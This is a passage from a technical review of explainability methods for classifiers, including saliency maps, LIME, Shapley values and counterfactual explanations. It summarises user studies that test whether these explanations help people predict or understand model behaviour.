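|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Placebo | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM added 21 percentage points on the husky task. A blurry highlight over the ground is enough there, because anyone can see that the ground is covered in snow. On the leaf task, each of the four methods added 7 to 10 points. On ImageNet, none of them helped, and people who had seen Grad-CAM maps did about 6 points worse than people who had seen no maps.

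*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers this work, concludes that maps are good enough for finding a bias in a simple setting but of little use in complex ones. One explanation it considers is that maps show where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Colin and colleagues found some support for this. Their measures of how hard it was to identify what the evidence was were better predictors of where maps would fail than the standard faithfulness metrics. Still, 15 examples may be too few for anyone to learn when a good network will go wrong, whatever explanation comes with them.

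### An ideal map

If maps fail because the software draws them badly, a perfect map should help. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested this with maps that the researchers drew themselves according to simple rules. The 43 participants, who all had experience with machine learning, did two tasks with networks that detected trains and buses.

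In one task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One network had learned from wrongly labelled images and mostly detected cars. The difference in highlighting between the two networks' ideal maps revealed the answer. In the other task, a form of counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change the network's answer. For this task, the ideal map highlighted the vehicle if the network had detected one. Otherwise it showed random specks, because blurring would not change the answer.

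Without maps, participants got 67.8% right on the first task and 56.9% on the second. With ideal maps available throughout, they got 75.6% and 68.1%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and neither SmoothGrad nor Grad-CAM produced a significant one. But the seven groups had about six people each, and the margins of error were around 10 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out that ideal maps help by 10 points. Still, the ideal maps fell well short of making the answers obvious, even to people with relevant experience.

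The participants' comments suggest why. Participants read the ideal maps in very different ways, although the rules behind the maps were simple. One person, for example, decided that a network "looks for long horizontal smears". People who had maps for every question mostly described reading each map on its own, while those who had seen maps only while studying more often looked for similar examples.

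### Ratings, performance and metrics disagree

Researchers choose between mapping methods by asking people to rate the maps, testing what people can do with them, or calculating a metric without involving people. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) used all three approaches on the same maps in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* and got a different result from each.

The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw maps from either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three images of one class and the map for each image. They then estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly and predicted which of six other images it would get right.

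| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed metrics on which it was best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than either of the other methods, and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics. One of these, Deletion, blacks out pixels in order from the brightest on the map to the dimmest and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. Better Deletion scores correlated with better estimates for two of the three kinds of map, but for several other metrics, better scores correlated with worse estimates. Colin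 and colleagues had likewise found that no faithfulness metric predicted which maps would be useful.

Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three points, and since every group saw maps, the experiment can't show that any of the maps helped. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to judge a network from its maps. They then got more than a third of their predictions wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

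Researchers still use ratings to evaluate saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether plain gradient maps gave enough information to understand the network's decision.

In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had labelled positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the largest gradients. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the five with the largest gradients. Participants said whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the label.

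On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations and rejected 2.41 of the five random ones. The real highlighting was clearly more convincing, but people still accepted random words about half the time, perhaps because they could see that the label was right and found a way to connect the words to it. The question also favors highlighting that makes sense to a human reader. If the model had relied on an odd word, a careful participant would have rejected a true explanation.

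### Do maps at least help people notice features?

One defence of saliency maps is that they point people to features they would otherwise overlook, even if this doesn't help people predict the output. The main evidence comes from Alqaraawi and colleagues, who asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. They sorted the answers into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general ones, such as background or image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers from people who had seen maps and 54.6% from those who had not.

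This shows that maps direct people's attention, but not that they direct it to the features the network relies on. Alqaraawi and colleagues counted features that a map could highlight, without testing whether the network depended on them. People who had seen maps also mentioned background and colour less often, which would be a problem if the network relied on either.

The study with ideal maps had mixed results. Five of the 12 people who saw ideal maps mentioned that one network confused cars with trains and buses, compared with one of the six who saw no maps. In the blurring task, however, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never turned a "no" into a "yes", compared with four of the 12 with ideal maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the possibility that studying maps one by one distracts people from obvious patterns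 in the results.

A critical forum post, *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, argues that maps only reveal which features of individual inputs a network attends to, so people can't learn much from them about other kinds of input. It also concedes that a map can be useful without being precise. For example, if someone has planted a small mark in the training images that makes the network misbehave, a map that only touches the mark is enough to make a person suspicious. The husky task worked in much the same way. The maps drew attention to the ground, and people could use the next few photographs to check whether the network was relying on it. A customer who receives one map with one decision can't make this check because they have no other examples.

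## Attribution by removing or varying parts of the input

Other attribution methods make large changes to the input, such as deleting a word from a review, and compare the model's outputs before and after. Because they don't calculate gradients, they also work on models that are not neural networks, including some in the experiments below.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one part of the input and records how far the score falls:

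aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

For text, *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) uses the name leave-one-out for attribution by removing parts of the input. For photographs, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering different parts of the image with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output to test whether the network has located the object or is using its surroundings. Plotting the change in output at each position gives a saliency map, which depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 pixels as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

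In the two-word network, a review with both "great" and "superb" keeps its score of 1 after removing either word alone, so occlusion gives each word an attribution of 0. Removing both words lowers the score to 0. Readers could discover this by editing the review themselves, but not from the two attributions.

Real classifiers' predictions are often just as hard to change by deleting one word. Pham and colleagues deleted a single word from each text in three datasets, and the classifiers' accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. When they deleted about half the words, accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points.

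### LIME

LIME removes several parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a procedure that works on any classifier:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
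5. Fit a linear model to the results, using only a few parts, and show its coefficients as the explanation.

If z records which parts a copy contains (1 for present, 0 for absent), the linear model is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … and LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where π(z) is the copy's weight.

The review with two words of praise has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which gives each word a coefficient of 0.5.

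| Words left in the copy | Network's score f | Linear fit g |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| one of the two | 1 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1.25 |

The fit is wrong by 0.25 in every case because a linear model can't level off. It gives the original review 1.25, a score the network never produces.

LIME's coefficients also depend on how it weights the altered copies. If each missing word halves a copy's weight, the coefficients fall from 0.5 to 0.33. They approach occlusion's zeros as the weighting more strongly favours copies close to the original. Random sampling adds variation, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. A reader who sees a single list of coefficients can't tell how much they would change in another run.

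A list of influential parts of the input can't show some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so the presence or absence of patches can't explain the label.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a prediction, software starts with no features, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. The formula is

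φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not include feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two words there are only two orders:

| Order of adding | "great" adds | "superb" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "great", then "superb" | 1 | 0 |
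| "superb", then "great" | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed a version called SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. First, the numbers and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature's number is zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number doesn't fall.

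Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computing time. A model with 15 features has 32,768 possible groups of features, and a photograph has far more, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of the groups.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME produces Shapley values with a particular set of weights. These weights force the linear model to match the network exactly when all parts are present and when all are absent. In the example, that moves the intercept from 0.25 to 0 and leaves each word at 0.5.

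### Why redundancy separates the methods

Removing a feature while all the others are present changes the output by the same amount as adding it last. Occlusion therefore measures a feature's effect only when it is added last, while Shapley values average its effect over every position in the order. If either of two words is enough to produce the prediction, the first one added accounts for the whole effect and the second adds nothing. LIME's coefficients also mix these two cases, because some of its altered copies of the input are already missing the other word.

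The opposite happens in ReLU(a + b − 1), the network that needs both words. The table shows the scores for "great" and "superb" when a review contains both.

| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Only occlusion distinguishes the two networks, but its scores don't add up to the review's score, which is 1 in both. They total 0 in one network and 2 in the other. Shapley values, like integrated gradients, do add up to the review's score.

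### What takes the place of a removed part

What replaces a removed part of the input can affect the result. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that a grey square placed over the background of a handwritten digit might itself look like a 0 or part of an 8 or 9. A change in the score may then come from the square as much as from what it covers.

In text, deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so some researchers have a language model fill the gap with likely words and average the results. Pham and colleagues found a serious fault in this approach. When "hot" was removed from "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the language model gave "hot" a probability close to 1 and put it back, so the classifier's score hardly changed and the word received an attribution near zero. The attribution stayed near zero after they randomised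 the classifier's weights, which showed that it reflected how predictable the word was rather than how the classifier used it.

SHAP replaces removed inputs with values from other cases and averages the network's outputs. The 0.5 for each word comes from treating a removed word as absent. If instead half of all reviews contain "great" and half contain "superb", independently of each other, the average score before either word is known is 0.75, and each word's Shapley value falls to 0.125. The network and the review are the same, so a reader needs to know what the review was compared with.

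### People's sense of fair credit

Tests in which people already know the rule that produces the output provide evidence that Shapley values match ordinary intuition. Lundberg and Lee told 52 crowd workers a story about three men who together earned money according to the best score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they won $5. Shapley values credit them with $3, $2 and nothing. Occlusion would credit the best player with only $1, because the group would have won $4 without him, and the others with nothing. The most common answer agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, which did not include occlusion.

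In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues asked 33 crowd workers to divide a "sickness score" between fever, cough and headache under four simple rules. The most popular division matched the Shapley values in all 12 cases, though individuals did not always agree. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reported an earlier test with 34 people, in which most split the credit equally between two joint causes but some gave more to the symptom that the model checked first.

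These people knew the rule and used it to divide the credit. Someone reading an explanation has to infer the rule from the numbers, and more than one rule can produce the same numbers.

### Is a fall in the score easier to understand?

Readers can picture occlusion, which removes part of the input and measures how much the score falls. A Shapley value is an average over many combinations of features, most of which the reader never sees. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, therefore expected occlusion to be easier to understand. They tested this with QCancer, a regression tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from 15 features.

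One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. According to the occlusion text, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" compared with not having that symptom, so the estimate without it would have been about 1.1%. The text listed four more increases, from 28.7 percentage points for age to 11.3 for loss of appetite. A reader who takes the five increases for shares of the risk will be badly misled. Because the features reinforce one another, the increases add up to more than 110 percentage points, over three times the whole risk.

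The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP scores as bar charts, a simpler format than the waterfall and force plots that SHAP software also offers. Half also saw occlusion charts, and the other half saw occlusion text. All participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
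| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Combined, the two occlusion formats did better than SHAP in both groups. But when Rago and colleagues compared the formats separately, only the occlusion text was significantly better than the SHAP chart. They caution that people may have preferred reading sentences to reading charts, whatever the numbers meant. They did not test SHAP as text because they found no wording that was both accurate and readable, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

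Participants also had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions. The estimated probability of a correct answer was about 32% for SHAP and 24% for occlusion among the public, and 24% and 39% among the students. Guessing would give 25%, and only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than that. Neither method's description was significantly easier to recognise, although the page before the question had explained the occlusion percentages in almost the same words as the correct answer.

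Most people could still identify the most important feature by finding the largest percentage, even without knowing what the percentages measured. When asked separately which feature was most important, 72% of the public and 86% of the students were right for at least three of their four patients.

### How people use a list of scores

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how lay users use such scores when predicting a model's output. First, 20 undergraduates thought aloud while working through cases with five features, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some cases came with signed attributions, drawn as red and blue bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others came with unsigned importance scores, which showed only how strongly each feature supported the prediction.

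With signed attributions, all participants used the same strategy of adding up the bars or roughly comparing the amounts of red and blue. With unsigned scores, they used several strategies. Some looked at the features with the highest scores and tried to remember a case with similar values. Others guessed from earlier cases which label each feature supported, then added up the scores, using those guesses as the signs.

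A few participants looked for patterns in the importance scores alone. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol. This rule fails because a feature's importance depends on its value, which the participant ignored. Others became confused, gave up on the explanation and relied on a few features that had seemed to matter before. That approach misses cases where a different feature decides the outcome.

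The larger study had 335 online participants and three datasets. Only the wine model was a neural network; the other two combined many decision trees. Each participant practised on 10 cases per session, then predicted the model's output for new ones, with and without explanations on the screen. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Income | Forest type | Wine |
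|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, visible during the test | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Unsigned, visible during the test | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Signed, practice only | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Unsigned, practice only | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| None | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because signed attributions largely give away the answer. Their sum indicates the model's output, so a person can predict it by adding up the bars, without learning anything about wine or forests. Once the explanations were removed, accuracy on forest type dropped from 94.7% to 56.6%, no better than for people who had never seen an explanation.

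Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend towards better predictions after practice with explanations, even when the explanations were hidden during the test. However, only one of their six pairwise comparisons with the group without explanations showed a significant difference, for unsigned scores on the wine data. They also excluded 165 people who had failed questions about how to read the display, so an unselected group would probably do worse.

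To estimate which strategies people had used, the researchers fitted a computer model of each strategy to the participants' answers. When participants saw unsigned scores, 37–39% appeared to guess each score's direction and add up the scores, which was the most accurate strategy. Another 22–35% appeared to ignore the explanation, and they generally did worst. Only 3–7% relied on patterns in the scores alone. These percentages exclude the 14% of participants whose answers looked random.

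### Seven methods compared on text

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, recruited 800 crowd workers to compare LIME with six methods that use a network's internals. In the main experiment, a language model had correctly classified 100 film reviews as positive or negative and 100 news items by topic. Workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words that a method had scored highest, with dots replacing the rest, and chose the label. Each score below is the percentage of texts that a majority of workers labelled correctly, averaged with more weight on the harder versions that showed fewer words.

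| Method | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Attention is the weight a language model gives to each word as it processes the others, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. LIME did slightly worse than random words on both datasets. Yet LIME had come first in earlier automated tests on film reviews, which measured how the model's confidence changed when software removed the highlighted words or kept only those.

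Seeing more words didn't always help workers. They correctly judged one review to be negative from its top 5 or 10 words, which included "problem", but misjudged it when they saw 20 or more. With LIME, 54 of the 100 film reviews had at least one such reversal, compared with 28 for integrated gradients.

The test measures whether the chosen words suggest the right label to a person, not whether they drove the model's output. A second experiment, using texts that the model had misclassified, shows the difference. Workers who saw the top five words chosen by integrated gradients gave the true topic for 50 of 100 news items. Their answers would have been wrong at least half the time as guesses of the model's output.

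Words that make no sense to a person can also be the most useful part of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same source but only 57% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the posts' headers. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of this classifier with explanations of a version trained without many of these words, and most could tell which classifier would work better on text from other sources.

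## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused loan applicant, for example, a change that would have led to approval. To find such a change, software usually looks for the input closest to the original that gets a different prediction.

### The nearest input with a different prediction

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the search for a counterfactual as

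minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, f is the model, y′ is the prediction wanted instead, and d measures the distance between the two inputs.

Suppose someone who earns $2,000 a month asks to borrow $5,000 over 24 months. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the model approve a loan if the monthly repayment, ignoring interest, is at most 10% of monthly income. The repayment would be $208.33 and the limit is $200, so the model refuses. Here are five possible changes:

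| Change | Repayment | Limit | Result | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income $2,050 | $208.33 | $205 | refused | 2.5% |
| Income $2,100 | $208.33 | $210 | approved | 5% |
| Loan $4,800 | $200 | $200 | approved | 4% |
| Income $2,050 and loan $4,900 | $204.17 | $205 | approved | 4.5% |
| Term 25 months | $200 | $200 | approved | 4.2% |

A change is valid if it alters the prediction. The first change is not valid, because the prediction is still a refusal. The closest option is the one with the smallest change, which among the valid options is the loan of $4,800. A sparse option changes few features, and the fourth option changes more than the others. The last option is implausible if the lender only offers terms of 12, 24 or 36 months.

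The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the software finds. The table uses the sum of the percentage changes. A straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, would make the fourth option the closest at 3.2%. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that many methods add up the changes because this favours sparse results. Units matter too, because if the software compared raw numbers, one extra month would count as 1 and a $200 reduction as 200, and it would nearly always change the term.

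To ensure that the counterfactual x′ is plausible, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, add the condition that it must belong to a set of plausible inputs. In their experiment, this set was the model's training data. The applicant may still be unable to make a plausible change, since few people can raise their income at will.

### Points and regions

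The counterfactual "Ask for $4,800" is a single point with one value for each feature, whereas a region gives a range for each feature. For this applicant, the region could be an income of $2,000 to $3,000, a loan of $3,000 to $4,800 and a term of 24 to 36 months. The model would approve every application within these ranges.

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) include this guarantee in their definition of a region, but note that some methods produce ranges without it. A region can also have a surprising upper limit. In one of their examples, the point is an applicant income of $854 and the range is $412 to $1,013, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who earns more than $1,013.

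### Counterfactuals for text and images

To produce a counterfactual for text, software usually looks for words to replace. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which replacements would affect the classifier most, then tries combinations of them. CLOSS is similar but takes its candidate words from a language model, so that the new sentence reads more naturally. Two other methods use a language model to rewrite the text. Polyjuice uses a model trained on pairs of original and altered sentences, while FIZLE prompts a general-purpose model, either in one step or by first prompting it to identify the important words.

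McAleese and Keane tried these methods on BERT, a small neural language model, trained for two tasks. One was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They used 1,000 texts for each task and counted how often BERT's label changed.

| Method | Film reviews | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% |
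| CLOSS | 96% | 99% |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% |
| FIZLE, one step | 88% | 42% |
| FIZLE, two steps | 85% | 26% |

Polyjuice and FIZLE produced more natural text but had no access to the classifier's gradients, so they could write a sentence that would change a person's answer but not the classifier's. FIZLE ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which newer language models have far surpassed, so its scores may be out of date. HotFlip and CLOSS could replace at most 30% of each text, which may explain some of their failures. Software can catch all these failures by running the classifier on the new text.

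For images, a common method changes the pixels step by step to make the following sum as small as possible:

(p(x′) − t)² + λ × Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The first part is the squared gap between the network's probability for the wanted class, p(x′), and a target t. The second part adds up the changes to all the pixels, and λ sets how much weight closeness to the original gets. If λ is too large, the search can return an image so close to the original that the label stays the same.

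A counterfactual image can change the network's label through pixel changes too small for anyone to see. It is valid, but a person comparing it with the original learns nothing. Some methods avoid this by searching only among images that a generative model, trained on similar pictures, can produce. These searches can fail to find a counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one of these methods, Revise, found none for 22% of images of handwritten digits.

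Searches for counterfactuals can also fail on tabular data. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) searched for counterfactuals for 2,108 cases about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and found valid ones for only 991.

### What each method gives for the two-word review

Deleting only "great" or only "superb" from the two-word review leaves its score at 1, so the smallest deletion that makes the label negative is both words.

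Software that allowed decimal inputs would find a closer counterfactual. The label turns negative as soon as the two inputs add up to 0.5, for example when "great" and "superb" are each 0.25. No review contains a quarter of a word, so a plausibility condition would rule this counterfactual out.

The table gives the result of each method covered so far that can be applied to this review. Grad-CAM is missing because the network has no convolutional layer. Where there are two numbers, the first is for "great" and the second for "superb".

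| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0, 0 | Very small changes to either input leave the score at 1 |
| SmoothGrad | almost 0, 0 | The same is true, on average, of slightly altered copies |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0, 0 | No positive signal reaches either word on the way back through the network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0, 0 | The original rules pass none of the score back to either word |
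| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | Each word gets half the rise in score from a review with neither word |
| Occlusion | 0, 0 | Deleting one word leaves the score at 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5, 0.5 | These are the slopes of the best linear fit to the four possible copies |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | Adding the word raises the score by 0.5 on average over both orders |
| Anchor | "great" occurs (or "superb" occurs) | While this word is present, the label stays positive |
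| Counterfactual | delete both words | This is the smallest deletion that makes the label negative |

All ten results are correct. The counterfactual is unusually informative here, provided the reader knows that it is the smallest change that flips the label. Deleting only one of the two words must then leave the label positive. Together with the original prediction and the counterfactual itself, this tells the reader the label for all four possible reviews. A reader who doesn't know that the change is the smallest could easily think that deleting "superb" would have been enough. With thousands of features instead of two, even a careful reader learns about only a tiny part of the model.

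### The argument from contrast

Developers often say that people find counterfactual explanations natural. They argue that people explain events by contrast, such as by saying why a lender refused a loan instead of approving it, and that people should therefore understand counterfactuals, which are also contrastive.

*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) cites good psychological evidence that people routinely imagine how events could have gone differently, and that this may help them do better next time. In these imagined versions, people tend to change events that were exceptional, recent or under their control. But this research mostly concerns alternatives that people imagine for themselves, in situations they already know something about.

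Counterfactual explanations are contrastive, but the contrast may not be the one the reader has in mind. An applicant may want to know why the model rejected her application but approved that of her neighbour, who earns the same. Software that looks for the smallest change that would get her application approved will not compare the two cases. It also does not prioritise changes she can control unless someone has specified which ones those are.

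Even if the contrast is the right one, users can find an explanation natural without learning how the model works. An applicant who reads that $4,800 would have been approved understands the sentence but still doesn't know the 10% rule, so she can't work out whether $7,000 over 36 months would be approved.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations in an experiment with a simulated insulin adviser for people with diabetes. According to Kuhl and colleagues, the counterfactuals made participants better at identifying the features behind the advice and seemed to make the system feel easier to understand. But Delaney and colleagues report that participants became no better at predicting the advice than people who had seen no explanation, and that they followed it even when it was wrong.

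Other results are mixed. Dai and colleagues found that counterfactuals led to about the same performance and helpfulness ratings as plain descriptions. Cai and colleagues tested examples with 1,150 people who drew doodles for a network to recognise. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, such as an avocado, seeing other people's drawings of avocados improved participants' understanding, but seeing similar drawings of pears or potatoes did not. In the experiment by Hase and Bansal described earlier, a series of edits ending in the opposite prediction also brought no significant gain.

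### Ranges are easier to use than single points

The format of a counterfactual can make a large difference. VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 online participants loan applications that a random forest, not a neural network, had rejected. The model used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term. Each participant saw counterfactuals as either points (specific values) or regions (ranges of values), presented in a table, in sentences or on number lines.

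Participants could see the explanations while they answered 12 questions. For each one, they chose the change most likely to lead to approval, judged whether a new application would be approved, or picked the feature of an approved application that would most likely lead to rejection if changed slightly.

| Average score | Point | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
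| Felt understanding (0–25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely" (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

All three differences were significant. The score for points was poor. Guessing would produce about 4.3 correct answers out of 12, assuming the chances of guessing correctly were 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three kinds of question.

Participants' comments suggest why regions helped. Of the 127 people who saw regions, 59 described checking whether the application's values fell within the ranges. Of the 125 who saw points, 45 judged an application by how close it was to the point. Judging by distance can give the wrong answer, because an application near the point may be on the wrong side of the model's boundary and a distant one may be on the right side.

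The experiment tested whether people could use an explanation while looking at it, not whether they had learned how the model works. Participants could answer many of the questions by checking whether numbers fell within a range, which favours region explanations. Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment didn't measure how much either type helps compared with no explanation.

Presentation had no clear effect on the number of correct answers, but it did affect speed. Participants took 6.0 minutes on average with number lines, 7.0 with tables and 8.2 with sentences. Only the difference between number lines and sentences was significant.

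People who felt they understood more also tended to score higher. The type of counterfactual may explain part of this link, because regions raised both felt understanding and scores, and the analysis did not adjust for this.

Some people understood the suggested change but still wanted a reason for it. In their comments, 69 participants were confused about why the model required particular values, especially when the suggestion was to ask for a larger loan. One wrote that the explanation was clear, "but WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

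### Learning a model from repeated counterfactuals

A person who sees many counterfactuals may be able to work out the model's rule. To test this without interference from prior knowledge, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer built a game about feeding aliens. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), the preprint of their 2023 paper, describes two experiments with crowd workers.

In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether their pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every second round, all players saw their last two choices. Half also saw counterfactuals, alternative choices that would have given a better result.

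In the first experiment, the growth of a player's alien pack depended on three plants. Adding leaves of plant 2 helped, up to a total of five, but only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The analysis included 39 players. The packs of the 20 who saw counterfactuals grew on average, while none of the other 19 players ended with more than two aliens, the minimum the game allowed. In a second experiment, with 43 players, growth depended on only two plants. Some players without counterfactuals made progress, but those with counterfactuals still did much better.

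Players could do better in the game by copying the choice shown in the counterfactual, without understanding why it was better. Their answers about which plants mattered are a better test of understanding. In the first experiment, players who had seen counterfactuals correctly classified 3.0 of the five plants as relevant or irrelevant, compared with 1.9 for the others. In the second, the scores were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a significant difference, but all the players who had seen counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the others.

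Kuhl and colleagues used the same game to compare the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones taken from the training data. Among the 74 players they analysed, those who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to teach players more about the data. The two groups did not differ in how useful they found the explanations or how well they identified the relevant plants. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that smaller changes are easier to take in, and that players could not recognise a plausible diet because the alien was imaginary. The result could be different for loans or illnesses, where people do have expectations.

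Warren, Keane and Byrne tested a simulated app that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. People who had studied counterfactual or causal explanations predicted the app's answers better than people who had seen neither. Counterfactuals improved prediction only slightly more than causal explanations did, but people found them more satisfying and trustworthy. People understood categorical features, which have a few separate values such as yes and no, better than continuous ones such as weight. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, while a reader given a counterfactual about a continuous feature still has to guess at what value the prediction changes.

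Readers could also help choose the counterfactual. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the alien game to compare two methods that let people set an allowed range for each plant. DiCE searches for a varied set of counterfactuals that are still close to the input, while UFCE searches for the nearest workable change to one, two or three features within those ranges.

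A study of two methods for generating counterfactual explanations, UFCE and DiCE, analysed data from 70 people without basic knowledge of AI, 24 of whom received no explanations. UFCE improved performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust, and people relied on its suggestions significantly more than on those from DiCE. Greater reliance is useful only if the suggestions are good, and it doesn't show that people understood them. The model being explained was a logistic regression, a linear model much simpler than a neural network.

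### How people's counterfactuals differ from software's

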